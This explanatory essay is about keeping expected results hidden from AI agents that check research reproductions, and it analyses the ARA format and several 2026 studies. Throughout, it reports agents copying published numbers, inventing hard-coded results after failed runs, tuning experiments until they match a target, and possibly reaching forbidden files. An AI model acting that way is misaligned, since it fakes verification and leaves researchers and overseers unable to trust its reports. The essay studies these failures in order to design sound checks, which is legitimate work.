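# Hiding expected results from AI agents that check experiments

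## Why a check can be passed without running the experiment

Scientists check a published result by running the experiment again and comparing the new number with the old one. In machine learning, AI agents have begun to take over this work. These are language models that can run programs, read files and work for hours on their own. Hugging Face's guide *Reproducing ICML 2026*, for example, instructs coding agents to reproduce the major claims of every paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The agent can normally read the paper, which contains the number its own result should match, so it can pass the check by repeating that number without running the experiment. One remedy is to hide the expected results from the agent until it has handed in its own.

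Suppose a paper reports 84.3% accuracy for a new image classifier, and someone asks an agent to confirm the figure. The agent installs the software and starts training, but training fails because the graphics card runs out of memory. The agent's final report still gives an accuracy of 84.1%. A second training run would normally differ from the published figure by about that much, so a reader records the result as confirmed, even though the agent never finished training the classifier.

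Whether this counts as a failure depends on what reproduction means. *RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 100 machine learning papers, counts a result as reproduced when the agent runs the experiment itself and gets the reported value, within a tolerance. The tolerance allows for differences between honest reruns. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) describes replication as getting the same results from the same experiment, apart from differences due to the sensitivity of the equipment and uncontrollable randomness.

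A verification agent is an agent that checks whether a reported result holds. The expected value is the number it should arrive at, here 84.3%. The grader is the program, model or person that has the expected value and decides whether the agent passes. A false pass is one the agent gets without faithfully running the experiment, whether or not it meant to deceive anyone. NIST, the US standards institute, takes the same view of cheating in AI evaluations generally, holding that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent spoils the measurement whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better.

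### Three ways to a false pass

The easiest way to pass a check without running the experiment is to copy the expected result. The agent finds 84.3% in the abstract, in a results table or in a log file that came with the code, or remembers it from training, and reports it as its own measurement, perhaps with the last digit changed. The agents in *RECLAIM* knew the target value, so a second model audited their logs to trace every reported number to the program run that produced it. In 9 of the 400 runs, the main failure was that the agent had copied a number from the authors' released files.

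An information barrier is any arrangement that keeps expected values out of everything the agent can read, recall or query while it works. An effective barrier prevents the agent from copying those values. *The Last Human-Written Paper* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026) proposes a format for publishing research to machines, the Agent-Native Research Artifact, whose separate store for results is one example of such a barrier.

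An agent can also run real experiments and adjust them until the result matches the paper's. Suppose training works and yields 81.0%, but the paper reports 84.3%. The agent changes the learning rate, tries another random seed, finds something to correct in the evaluation code, and reports the first configuration that lands near 84.3%. A computation produced every number and the logs would show genuine runs, so this is not fabrication. The problem is that the agent stopped looking for errors once its result agreed with the paper.

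A barrier that hides the expected results takes away the exact target, so the agent no longer knows when to stop. It can still push the results toward the method the authors hoped would win, because the description of an experiment usually makes clear which one that is. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) recounts a case study in which agents ran many near-identical training runs and submitted the best result for each dataset. Agents can do this without knowing any expected value.

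The agent could also have made up the 84.1%. An agent that has read a lot about image classifiers knows roughly what they score and can write down a plausible number. *PRBench* (2026), a benchmark of 30 physics reproduction tasks, reports that agents tend to do this when their simulation crashes or will not converge. They fill the output files with hard-coded values (fixed numbers with no computation behind them) or a hand-fitted curve, although the instructions prohibit it. *Beyond fabrication* cites an estimate that about 80% of inspected cases contained fabricated or invalidated results.

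Hiding the expected results can't stop an agent from making up a number, because the agent doesn't need to see them to invent one. But the made-up number can then match the expected value only by luck, and it often doesn't. In one *PRBench* task, the made-up data were wrong by orders of magnitude in several key figures.

### What a match proves

How much a match is worth depends on how often the agent would have matched anyway. The relevant quantity is a ratio:

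P(match given a real run) / P(match given no run)

By Bayes' rule, seeing the result multiplies the odds that the agent ran the experiment by this ratio, so a ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged.

Suppose a faithful rerun lands within the tolerance 90% of the time, missing otherwise because of the random seed or different hardware, while an agent that copies the expected result always matches. A match is then 0.9 times as likely from a real run as from copying, so it lowers the probability of a real run from 50% to about 47%. A miss would be evidence of a real run, because a copier never misses. A match also doesn't show that the paper's result is correct, since a copier would match even a typing error, such as 84.3% for 74.3%.

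When the value is hidden, an agent that hasn't run the experiment can only guess. If such a guess falls within the tolerance 5% of the time, the ratio rises to 0.9/0.05 = 18, and a match moves even odds of a real run to 18 to 1, or about 95%. If real runs were rarer to begin with, say one in ten, the same match would raise the chance of a real run only to about 67%.

Most real barriers will fall between these cases, because some agents will find the value and others won't. The table uses the same made-up rates and varies only the share of copiers.

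| What agents do when they have no run | P(match given no run) | Ratio | Chance of a real run after a match, starting from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| All copy | 100% | 0.9 | 47% |
| Half copy, half guess | 52.5% | 1.7 | 63% |
| One in ten copies, the rest guess | 14.5% | 6.2 | 86% |
| All guess | 5% | 18 | 95% |

If a leak reaches one agent in ten, the ratio falls by about two thirds. Runs adjusted to match the expected result have a similar effect. They belong in the denominator with the copied results, because an agent that can see its target and has enough compute will usually reach it.

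The 90% is probably generous for current agents. In *RECLAIM*, 72 of the 148 runs that carried out the experiment faithfully landed within the tolerance (about 49%). Salunkhe and colleagues cannot say how many of the misses were due to the agent rather than to seeds and hardware. They also did not test models from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google, so stronger agents may do better. At 49%, though, a match from an agent that could see the expected result is evidence *against* a real run, lowering a 50% probability that it ran the experiment to about 33%. If the result is hidden and the guessing rate is still 5%, a match raises that probability to about 91%.

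The 5% chance of passing without running the experiment may also be too low. Where a paper states no tolerance, *RECLAIM* accepts anything within 5% of the reported value, so for a reported 84.3% it accepts roughly 80.1% to 88.5%. An agent that knows the field could guess a value in that range much more than 5% of the time. If it did so 40% of the time, the ratio in the first example would be 2.25 instead of 18, even with the barrier fully intact.

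### A barrier that holds

A barrier holds when changing the hidden value changes nothing that the agent can observe. If the reported result were 61.7% instead of 84.3% and the experiment were unchanged, the agent should get the same prompt, the same files with the same names and sizes, and the same error messages. If it does, its report cannot depend on the hidden value, and an agent that hasn't run the experiment has to guess the result. An agent that runs the experiment may still get 84.3%, because its measurement depends on the data and the method.

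Computer security has had a name for this property since 1982. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference: one group of users does not interfere with another if what the first group does has no effect on what the second can see. They made this exact with a model of a machine that receives a sequence of commands, *w*, from various users. Write *w*ᵤ for what user *u* sees after the sequence, and P(*w*) for the same sequence with every command from the first group deleted. The first group does not interfere with the second if

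*w*ᵤ = P(*w*)ᵤ

for every possible sequence *w* and every user *u* in the second group. In other words, the second group could never tell whether the first had done anything at all. One of their examples concerns a file that did not exist at the start. If the first group's power to create and edit the file does not interfere with *u*, then *u* will always get the answer that there is no such file. For a verification agent, the first group is whoever writes down the expected value, and even a results file that the agent can see but not open would break the condition.

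A locked folder is only a means of keeping the expected results from the agent. Purdue University's lecture notes *Non-interference and Non-deducibility* make the same point about an older model of access control, which describes mechanisms for preventing illegal flows of information but doesn't define what it means to have no such flows.

The imagined change to the value has to start with what the authors published. If only the grader's copy changes, an agent that memorised 84.3% from the published paper sees no difference, and the barrier appears to hold although the agent knows the answer. If the paper had reported 61.7% instead, the text, the code release and the training data of later models would all be different too.

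This starting point also covers inference. Goguen and Meseguer explicitly leave aside cases where someone works out forbidden information from permitted information, but such cases are common in papers. For example, if 84.3% is blanked out but the next sentence reports a gain of 3.0 points over a baseline of 81.3%, the agent can still work out the result. That sentence counts as a leak because the authors would have had to write it differently if the result had been different.

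Strict noninterference can be too strong a requirement. A password prompt violates it by revealing to a stranger whether a guess was right, and a grader's "pass" or "fail" violates it in the same way. A verdict that arrives after the agent has submitted its final number is harmless for that run. If the agent gets verdicts during the work and can try again, each one reveals a little more about the expected result. Nelson, Bornholt and colleagues compared formally verified systems and found that they used different specifications of noninterference, often with small variations that made the security implications harder to judge. Anyone who says that a verification agent works behind a barrier should therefore specify which observations the barrier covers and for how long.

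### Blind analysis and financial walls

People have long used barriers like this on themselves. Klein and Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics* begins with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed able to add. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst proposed a trial in which nobody in the room knew both numbers, and Hans could no longer produce the sum. The horse had been watching the onlookers, who unknowingly showed him when to stop tapping.

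In physics, the main worry is that experimenters will adjust their work until it gives the result they expect. Frank Dunnington, who measured the electron's charge-to-mass ratio in 1932, warned that it is easy to "unconsciously work toward a certain value". To prevent this, Dunnington had a machinist build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, the 340 degrees it needed. Without the exact angle, Dunnington could not calculate the result or steer towards it. Four measurements of the speed of light between 1930 and 1940 differed from later ones by about 17 km/s, and a later review suggested that investigators had searched for errors only until they got close to the accepted value. Klein and Roodman treat such histories as circumstantial evidence, because measurements that shared a technique with an undiscovered flaw would show a similar pattern.

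Modern experiments often do in software what Dunnington did with the angle. The computer adds a secret random offset to the result, and the team learns the offset only after finishing the analysis, as Edge's *Blind Analysis* explains. Klein and Roodman write that blinding solves "one and only one problem", the unintended influence of the experimenter's expectations, and cannot remove intentional bias. The comparison with AI agents is weakest here because the agent with the failed training run, unlike Dunnington, had no real measurement to be blind to.

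Financial firms have to plan for people who would profit from the hidden information. A bank's advisers may hear of a merger before the market does, and the bank must keep that knowledge from its traders. JD Supra, a legal publisher, quotes a definition of the wall between such departments as a "self-enforced" barrier of systematic procedures and structures. Self-enforcement has a mixed record. SEC (2012), a staff report from the US securities regulator, covers how brokers handle confidential information. According to the law firm Proskauer, the staff examined 19 firms and was concerned about how much groups with such information interacted with others inside and outside the firm. Hedge Fund Law Report's *SEC Charges Broker-Dealer Over Information Barrier Failures* covers a separate case, in which the regulator alleged that a firm's traders had unrestricted access to customer information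 while the firm publicly described its controls.

Waites (2026) argues in *Artificial Organisations* that software can enforce information barriers more reliably than rules can. A banker or peer reviewer can break a rule, but an agent with no programmatic access to a document cannot consult it, whatever its instructions or incentives. That seems right for the restricted document itself, but if the same number is also in a log file in the code release, the agent can read it there. Whoever builds the barrier therefore has to find the other copies first.

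## Storing the experiment plan apart from its results

Liu and colleagues want researchers to publish an Agent-Native Research Artifact (ARA), a folder of text files and code, as the main record of a project, with the paper as one way of displaying it. An ARA keeps results in their own folder, apart from the experiment logic, which describes what to test and how. A conference could then give a verification agent the experiment logic and withhold the results. Because every result has a fixed place from the start, there should be fewer stray copies to find later.

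The format mostly addresses a different problem, that papers give agents too little information. The benchmark PaperBench breaks the reproduction of 23 machine learning papers into 8,921 requirements. Liu and colleagues had a language model compare each requirement with the paper, and the papers fully specified only 45.4% of the requirements. The most common gap was a missing hyperparameter, a setting such as the learning rate that researchers choose before training. In a blog post, Liu and colleagues point out that such details may exist only in a lab notebook, a Slack thread or the original author's memory.

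### The four folders

The `logic` folder explains the research. It contains the problem, the claims, the experiment plans, the algorithm and a list of heuristics (practical tricks that make the method work). Each claim needs a statement, a status, a criterion for proving it false and a pointer to the experiment that supports it.

The code and settings go in `src`. If the contribution is an algorithm, this folder contains only the core modules, called the kernel, and the agent writes the rest. The kernel is often ten to a hundred times smaller than the full repository. If the contribution is the engineering itself, as with a system for training on many machines, the folder contains the whole repository and an added index. The amount of real code in the folder can matter a lot. According to a work log for one PaperBench paper, 1 of 10 subtasks was completed with a pseudocode version, and all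 10 were completed with a version containing real code.

The `trace` folder stores the project's history as a branching tree of questions, decisions, experiments, dead ends and changes of direction. Exact result tables, training curves and logs go in `evidence`. A short overview file, `PAPER.md`, sits above the four folders so that an agent can decide whether to read further.

Researchers don't have to fill all this in by hand. One tool goes through each session between a researcher and a coding agent and files what happened. Another, the ARA Compiler, is a long set of instructions that a coding agent follows to convert an existing paper and its code into this format. The most important of these instructions for an information barrier is that `experiments.md`, the file of experiment plans, may not contain exact results. Each plan gives the setup, procedure, metrics and expected outcome, but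 the outcome may only be given as a direction, such as "method A outperforms method B".

### Review without the reported numbers

Liu and colleagues pair the format with a three-level review system. At Level 1, a script checks that the required files and fields exist and that the cross-references work. At Level 2, an agent reads the package and judges whether the evidence supports the claims, but runs no code. Kortix's *ara rigor reviewer*, a marketplace copy of this agent's instructions, tells it to take the reported evidence at face value. A package with invented results could therefore pass both levels.

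At Level 3, an agent tests the paper's claims by running experiments. The system first ranks the claims, favouring those in the paper's list of contributions and those that many other claims depend on. The agent then runs small versions of the experiments, with less data, fewer passes over it or toy configurations, until it has used up a compute budget set by the venue. It marks any claim the budget doesn't cover as unverified. Full-scale reproduction is optional and would usually come after acceptance.

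These small runs are directional checks, which test whether a claimed ordering such as "A beats B" holds. They don't require the exact numbers, since a classifier trained on a tenth of the data can't be expected to reach 84.3%.

According to Liu and colleagues, the Level 3 agent receives "only the code kernel and algorithm descriptions" and never the reported numbers. This is meant to stop it from fabricating a result by copying the expected value and reporting it as computed. Taken literally, the quoted list excludes even the experiment plan, although the agent needs some statement of what to test. According to other passages, the agent can read everything in the ARA except the evidence folder.

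### One experiment, file by file

In this made-up experiment, the image classifier reportedly reaches 84.3%, against 81.3% for a baseline, and the gain comes from blending pairs of training images. The table shows how someone might file the experiment. The last column follows the literal description of Level 3.

| File | Contents | Does it give away the result? | Does the Level 3 agent get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
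| `PAPER.md` | Abstract: the classifier reaches 84.3%, 3.0 points above the baseline | Yes | No |
| `logic/problem.md` | Observation: earlier classifiers stop at 81.3% | The baseline's | No |
| `logic/claims.md` | Claim C01: blending images improves accuracy; false if the gain is under 1 point | Direction and a minimum gain | In some form, since it has to test the claim |
| `logic/experiments.md` | Experiment E01: train both classifiers on the same data and compare test accuracy. Expected outcome: the new one scores higher | Direction | Unclear |
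| `logic/solution/algorithm.md` | Formula and pseudocode for blending | No | Yes |
| `logic/solution/heuristics.md` | Raise the learning rate slowly, or accuracy falls to about 80% | Partly | Unclear |
| `src/configs/training.md` | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs | No | Unclear |
| `src/execution/blend.py` | The code that blends the images | No | Yes |
| `trace/exploration_tree.yaml` | Experiment: 84.3%. Dead end: blending three images gave 80.2% | Yes | No |
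| `evidence/tables/table2.md` | 84.3%, 81.3% and every other cell of the table | Yes | No |

An agent that gets only the algorithm and the code has to train both classifiers to learn how accurate they are. One that gets everything except the evidence folder can read 84.3% in the overview file before it opens any code.

### The same split as a training task

Liu and colleagues also describe every ARA as a ready-made training environment. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Here the task would come from `experiments.md`, and the grader would score the attempt against the evidence folder. For plan E01, the model would train the two classifiers and report their accuracies, and the grader would reward results near 84.3% and 81.3%. The trace folder's record of which suggestions the original researchers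 accepted, rejected or revised would also provide a signal of good judgement.

Leaking the expected results does more damage in training than in a single review. If the model can open the evidence folder, it can copy the results and earn the full reward with almost no compute, and training reinforces the copying. The model could then try to copy results when checking papers it has never seen.

Keeping the folder closed may not be enough either. The reward depends on the hidden value, so a model that attempts E01 thousands of times gets thousands of hints about that value. It could eventually learn to answer 84.3% without training a classifier. Using many different experiments and repeating each one only a few times should reduce this problem. Liu and colleagues did not train a model this way, so it is unclear how serious the problem would be.

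### Results outside the evidence folder

The numbers in the example's other files follow the format's instructions and the excerpts that Liu and colleagues print from the ARA of their own paper. That ARA's abstract contains the headline results, and its problem file gives the 45.4% figure as an observation, although the figure came from the paper's own experiment.

The exploration tree has a result field for experiments, and one entry gives the share of tokens in a large set of agent runs that went on dead ends, 59.2%. A session log in the same folder contains reproduction test scores for a particular paper, 88.2% for an agent with an ARA and 93.2% for an agent with the conventional materials. Both scores are identical to those in the published results. An agent asked to repeat that comparison could find both expected values without opening the evidence folder.

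Heuristics can narrow down a result without giving it exactly. In an ARA for a programming task, one heuristic puts the ceiling for a family of approaches at roughly 5% to 10% of problems solved. A criterion for proving a claim false can also narrow down the result, because "false if the gap is under 10 points" implies that the measured gap was larger.

These numbers are there because a record of a dead end is much less useful if it omits how badly the attempt went. The compiler is also supposed to preserve every number from the paper somewhere in the package. The format's aim of giving an agent everything it could use therefore conflicts with its aim of keeping the answers in one place.

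Later instructions add more places where results can appear. Kortix's *ara compiler*, a copy of a newer version of the compiler, adds a field for raw support to each claim in the logic folder. The Level 2 reviewer in Kortix's copy writes its report to the top level of the package and must quote the exact text behind each criticism. If it criticises a results table, the quoted cells can end up outside the evidence folder before Level 3 begins.

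No automated check seems to enforce the rule against exact results in the plans. The Level 1 checks that Liu and colleagues list, like those in Kortix's copy, confirm that each plan has an expected outcome but don't look for numbers in it. A script could search the other files for every value in the evidence tables. It would find "84.3%" but would probably miss "about 84%" or "3.0 points above the baseline".

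Numbers like these influence agents that read them. In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues asked agents to beat a reference score on five open-ended tasks and gave some agents an ARA with the results of earlier attempts. On a chatbot training task, the agent noted after about six minutes that no earlier run had reached the reference score of 0.85 and that the best had scored 0.8184. It then kept to variants of the reference method. On a GPU programming task, the agent with the ARA took an early lead but stuck to the design recommended in its records, and an agent without those records overtook it. These agents were supposed to use the records, but earlier results shouldn't steer an agent that is meant to check a result independently.

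For those tasks, the researchers did filter by content. They removed every earlier attempt that had beaten the reference score so that no agent could copy a winning solution, and they applied the filter twice. They don't describe a filter like this for Level 3.

Withholding a whole folder can also remove information the agent needs. According to the session log with the 88.2% score, hyperparameters had ended up in the evidence folder instead of the settings file. An honest agent without access to that folder would have had to guess them, and might have failed for that reason alone. Giving the agent a short list of approved files, as the literal version of Level 3 does, and checking that they include the settings is probably safer.

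### When the direction is enough to pass

Even if all of this works and the agent never sees 84.3% or 81.3%, it can pass the directional check by reporting that the new classifier beat the baseline, which the plan already states under "expected outcome". At Level 3 the direction is the expected value, so an agent that reads the plan already knows the expected answer. The barrier also fails the test of changing the hidden result, because the plan would have a different expected outcome if the baseline had won.

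Liu and colleagues think a plan that gives the expected direction of a result, but no numbers, allows blind reproduction. This is true if the agent has to produce numbers and a grader compares them with the hidden ones, but not if the check asks only for the direction, which the plan already gives. The Level 3 agent also has to report any divergence from the expected outcome, which suggests that it is supposed to know that outcome in advance.

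Deleting the expected result from the plan would help only a little, because the claim implies the same direction. Researchers also seldom publish a new method that lost to its baseline, so "the new method wins" is a good guess for almost any headline comparison.

A match on direction alone is weak evidence that the agent ran the experiment. Suppose a faithful small-scale run confirms the direction 90% of the time and a guess is right 95% of the time. The ratio of the first rate to the second is about 0.95, so a pass is very slight evidence against a real run. Even if the agent could only guess by tossing a coin, the ratio would be 1.8, and a pass would raise a 50% chance of a real run to just 64%. The hidden number in the earlier example gave a ratio of 18.

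A failed check is better evidence than a passed one that the agent ran the experiment, as in the earlier example of copying. The check could still be wrong about the paper, because a method that needs a lot of data may lose in a small version of the experiment. Level 3 might therefore be more useful for finding claims that deserve a closer look than for certifying the rest.

Testing direction is still useful because older papers often omit details needed to match the exact numbers. Liu and colleagues argue that getting the right ordering shows that the code captures the core idea. Testing direction also takes far fewer resources. Its weakness is that an agent may easily predict the ordering, though some orderings are harder to predict than others.

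In their own results, for example, a guess that ARAs would beat conventional papers would be right about the overall reproduction score, but right about the final score on only three of the five open-ended tasks. On one of the other two, training a small language model under tight restrictions, the agent with the ARA won when both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and lost when both used Sonnet 4.6.

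A better directional check would use comparisons like these or require a complete ranking of several variants. Five variants have 120 possible orders, though an informed guess would be right more often than one time in 120, because removing part of a method usually makes it worse. The plan would also have to leave out the expected outcome, contrary to the current rule. The grader could also ask for the measured values and compare them with the hidden ones.

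### The reproduction test

The main evidence on whether agents can reproduce research from an ARA comes from a test on 15 PaperBench papers with public code. Liu and colleagues wrote ten tasks for each paper, with 1,743 requirements across the 150 tasks. Two agents attempted each task, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the same token budget. One worked from the ARA and the other from the PDF and the code repository. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then graded each requirement as met, partly met or not met, without being told which materials the agent had used.

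The agents with ARAs scored 64.4% and the others 57.4%, with harder tasks counting for more. The gap grew from 4.9 points on easy tasks to 8.5 on hard ones. On one reinforcement learning paper, the agent with the ARA rewrote the original code in another framework and trained 17 models, while the agent without it struggled with the original software and attempted only three training runs.

The size of the ARA's advantage is less certain than the headline figures suggest. A plain average of the 15 per-paper scores is 61.6% for the ARA and 56.0% for the conventional materials. These averages may differ from the headline figures because the latter pool requirements across papers. Liu and colleagues count eight wins for the ARA, five ties and two losses, but in their per-paper scores the conventional materials lead by at least five points on three papers.

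A bigger problem is that the compiler built the ARAs from PaperBench's expert rubric as well as the paper and code, and the judge's requirements came from the same rubric. The other agent didn't get the rubric. Liu and colleagues disclose that they used it to supply details missing from the papers, which is reasonable for showing what a complete package could do. But the test is a poor guide to how an ARA built from the paper and code alone would perform, and part of the gain may come from information in the rubric about what the judge would look for.

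To prevent agents from repeating the published results, the researchers replaced each result in the prompts with "[X]%". But both agents could look up the missing numbers in their files. The researchers list the overview file and the `logic`, `src` and `evidence` folders among the ARA agent's materials, and the other agent had the unmasked PDF. The trace folder isn't on the list, so the test left out the project's history but included `evidence`, the folder that the barrier is supposed to withhold.

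Three of the 30 runs contained fabricated results. The agent with the ARA for the paper labeled "self-expansion" reported identical accuracies for every configuration. It seems more likely to have invented these numbers than copied them, since accuracies in a real results table would normally vary. Two agents with conventional materials reported plausible values after they failed to finish training. It is unclear from the published description where their numbers came from.

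The judge caught all three cases, but it would have had more trouble noticing a copied value with the right digits, so three is best read as a minimum. Liu and colleagues conclude that structured artifacts reduce fabrication without eliminating it, but one case against two, in 15 runs each, is too little evidence of a reduction.

The Level 3 agent is supposed to work without the evidence folder, but the agents in this experiment had it. Liu and colleagues therefore shouldn't treat the experiment as a test of Level 3 or call 64.4% its verification rate, as they do in their evaluation of the review system. The score also gives credit for steps such as installing software and setting up models, so it is not the share of claims whose direction held up.

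The test also included no claims known to be false. For Level 2, the researchers planted 115 errors in 23 ARAs, and the reviewing agent found 95. They did nothing similar for Level 3, so its ability to catch a false result is unknown. The experiment shows something about how well agents work from ARAs, but the barrier remains untested. Testing it would mean running the same agent on the same packages, once with the evidence folder open and once with it closed. Replacing 84.3% with 61.7% throughout some of the packages, while leaving the code alone, would then show whether the agent's reports match the stored number or the experiment's actual result.

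### What the released tools leave out

Liu and colleagues state that their system does not yet have sandboxed execution, which would limit the agent to the files it is allowed to use. It also lacks fine-grained access control for the exploration tree and a way to detect suspicious content. Without a sandbox, separate folders only organise the files, because an agent that can run shell commands can usually open any of them. Whoever runs the check can easily work around this by copying the approved files to another machine. The lack of access control for the exploration tree is harder to work around, because the tree mixes results with explanations of what went wrong.

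Later releases have focused on making and displaying ARAs. *Agent-Native Research Artifacts* (Liu, Pei and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, describes the evidence folder as "separable for access control and verification". The four tools it presents record a project, convert existing papers, draw the exploration tree and carry out the Level 2 review, but none runs Level 3. The project's public repositories now also include a program from ARA-Labs that validates packages and displays them in a browser. The program's documentation links to a public collection of ARAs built from the two benchmarks in the study, but does not describe a way to give an agent a package without its results.

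## Removing the results from the paper

Most published results exist only in ordinary papers, with numbers in the abstract, text, tables and figures. Before an agent can check such a paper without seeing its results, someone has to turn the paper into a task that leaves them out. They can blank out the numbers and give the agent what is left, or withhold the paper and give the agent a new description of its methods.

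In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) withheld 48 economics and political science papers from agents. They gave the agents each paper's original data and a description of its methods, and the agents had to write the analysis from scratch. In early versions of the system, the agents could see the results and often copied them directly. The researchers cite this copying as a reason for hiding the results, but they don't say how often it happened.

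### From paper to task

A language model reads the whole PDF and writes the methods description. The description covers the research question, the data sources, the cleaning steps and the design of every table, including its caption, its row and column labels and the regressions behind it. A regression estimates how one quantity changes with another, such as turnout with income, and each estimate is called a coefficient. The model's instructions forbid it to include coefficients or to say whether an effect was positive, negative, large or small. The researchers also check the table descriptions for numerals.

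Another model call reads the tables from images of the pages. For each cell, it records the value, the type of statistic and the number of significance stars (asterisks marking results unlikely to be due to chance alone). This copy becomes the answer key. The agent gets a second copy with every value and star removed, and has to fill it in.

A model also chooses the data. It looks through the replication package, the data and code published with the paper, and picks the least processed files that are enough for the analysis, so the agent has to clean the data itself. This probably also keeps out some files that contain finished results.

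The agent works in a folder that holds its instructions, the methods description, the empty tables and a link to the data. It writes one Python script per table and runs it. Most of the original analyses were in Stata or R, so an agent that had memorized the code would still have to translate it into Python. After the agent finishes, a program compares the completed tables with the answer key cell by cell.

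### How close the agents came

The 48 papers contain 222 usable tables with 14,214 filled cells, of which 5,149 are coefficients. The Institute for Replication, which organises checks of social science papers, had already classified all 48 as fully reproducible. A mismatch is therefore more likely to come from the agent, the description or missing data than from an error in the published numbers. For the same reason, the study can't show whether an agent that can't see the published results would catch a false one.

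Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and scaffold, the program that lets a model run commands and edit files. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, all of which now have successors. GPT-5.4 did best in the OpenCode scaffold, where it also used the most tokens and cost the most.

The agents' coefficients had the same sign as the original in 75% to 91% of cases, depending on the pair. Always guessing "positive" would have been right 68% of the time. Even the best pair's rate is only about 1.3 times that, so a matching sign is weak evidence that the agent ran anything.

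These figures also leave out coefficients that the agent never produced. The best pair filled in 86% of the coefficients, and the pair with the lowest sign agreement filled in 79%. If blanks count as misses, they got roughly 78% and 59% of the signs right, and always guessing "positive" would have scored higher than the second pair. A blank is still better than an invented number, because the reader can see that the check is incomplete.

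A stricter test requires the agent's coefficient to be within 1.96 standard errors of the original. The standard error measures a coefficient's statistical uncertainty, and the usual 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the coefficient. The best pair passed for over 80% of the coefficients it produced, and every pair passed for more than half.

An agent that guessed zero for every coefficient would pass this test on those that aren't statistically significant at the 5% level, because they are within 1.96 standard errors of zero. Kohler and colleagues don't report how many coefficients were insignificant. If 40% were, a pass from the best pair would have a ratio of about 2, far below the 18 in the earlier example with a hidden accuracy.

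Exact matches are much better evidence. The strongest agents matched the published value to the last printed digit for more than 40% of the coefficients and standard errors they produced. A guess would seldom get every digit of a coefficient right, and even less often get its standard error right too. Unless the agents copied or remembered these numbers, they must have computed them.

### Enforcing the barrier

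Kohler and colleagues write that "agents never see the original code, results, or paper". But the paper and the replication package stayed on the same machine, outside the agent's folder. The researchers instructed the agent to stay inside the folder and not to search for the paper online, and they restricted web access as far as the scaffolds' settings allowed. Keeping the results hidden therefore depended partly on the agent following instructions, and the researchers audited the logs afterwards to check whether it had.

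In the audit, a script first searches each log for full file paths and web addresses and sorts them into allowed and forbidden. GPT-5.4-mini then reads the log and the agent's files and rates the run from clean to severe violation. The model tended to flag too many runs, so the researchers inspected the severe cases by hand and repeated any run with a confirmed breach.

The researchers don't report how many runs this audit flagged, how many breaches they confirmed or how many runs they repeated. Those counts would be the best evidence about the barrier. If the audit found no breaches in more than 300 runs, agents probably seldom tried to get at the originals. If it found 30, it probably missed a few others, and the published results would include them. Readers can't tell from the grades which case is true, because the repeated runs replaced the ones with known breaches.

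Keeping the originals on another machine would have been safer. The grader needs them only after the agent has finished, so the agent would have lost nothing.

In a separate audit, GPT-5.4-mini checked the agents' scripts for hard-coding. It rated 293 runs as clean and flagged 42, about one in eight, for at least some suspected hard-coding. The clean runs had a mean grade of 3.03 and the flagged runs 2.55, on a scale where A is 5 and F is 0.

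If the agents in those 42 runs had copied the hidden values, their grades should have been higher than average. The lower grades suggest that the agents made up most of the hard-coded numbers. This is only weak evidence, because a difficult paper could both lower the grade and make an agent more likely to hard-code, and a run could have a low average even if one table was copied. Kohler and colleagues also caution that the comparison doesn't show how hard-coding affects individual results.

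Repeated runs give better evidence against widespread copying. The researchers had two agents work on 20 of the papers three times each. When they compared the same coefficient across an agent's runs, 25% to 32% of the pairs differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors. If an agent had been copying the hidden numbers, its runs would have agreed much more closely. This variation also makes a single mismatch poor evidence against a paper, since the same agent might match the published value on its next attempt.

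### Ten papers around the training cutoff

An agent can also know a result from its training data, even if the tables in the paper have been emptied. The 48 papers appeared between 2020 and 2023, and the training data of the OpenAI and Anthropic models ran to August 2025, so those models could have seen any of the papers.

To test whether this helped, Kohler and colleagues had Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and Codex with GPT-5.4 attempt ten other papers from the *Economic Journal*, five published before the cutoff and five after. Neither agent did significantly better on the older papers, and their grades on the newer ones were slightly higher.

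Ten papers are too few to reliably detect anything but a large advantage. If grades vary between papers with a standard deviation of one letter grade, a standard test with five papers on each side would miss a true advantage of a full letter grade about seven times in ten. The comparison could probably have shown that agents remembered most of the answers, but not that they remembered a few coefficients per paper. Economists also tend to circulate working papers long before publication, so earlier versions of some "new" papers may have been in the training data.

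Kohler and colleagues add that a remembered result would be hard to exploit because the agent has to turn it into working code. This argument is convincing for simple recall, but less so for an agent that tries several versions of an analysis, because a vague memory of the result could help it choose between them.

### Blanking out numbers in the text

The agent can keep the paper if someone removes the results from it. In *From Reproduction to Replication*, Kim, Wilf and colleagues (2025) removed all numerical results from the text of the four machine learning papers used in the AutoExperiment benchmark. The agent also gets the paper's code, with one or more important functions missing, and the command that runs the experiment. It has to write the missing functions, run the experiment and report results within 5% of the reference values.

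The reference values come from running the complete original code, not from the paper. To save time, Kim and colleagues also shortened some of the experiments. One example task asks for a model's score after a single pass through its training data. The expected value then differs from the published score, so an agent that finds or remembers the published score gains nothing. In a comparison of 92 runs, 96% of those that passed the shortened test also passed the full one.

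Changing the experiment like this protects the answer better than masking does, because the new answer was never in the paper. But it tests something slightly different. A match shows that the agent's code behaves like the authors' code, but someone still has to run the full experiment to check whether the published 84.3% holds.

With one function missing, the best agent passed 36.5% of the tasks. With two missing, the best pass rate was 9.6%, and with five, most agents passed almost none. The agents used models from 2024 and early 2025, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the rates are out of date. Still, the fall to almost zero suggests that the masked text didn't give the answers away, since agents that couldn't write the code could otherwise have passed by reporting them. Kim and colleagues did not run the benchmark with the numbers left in, so it is unclear how much copying the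 masking prevented.

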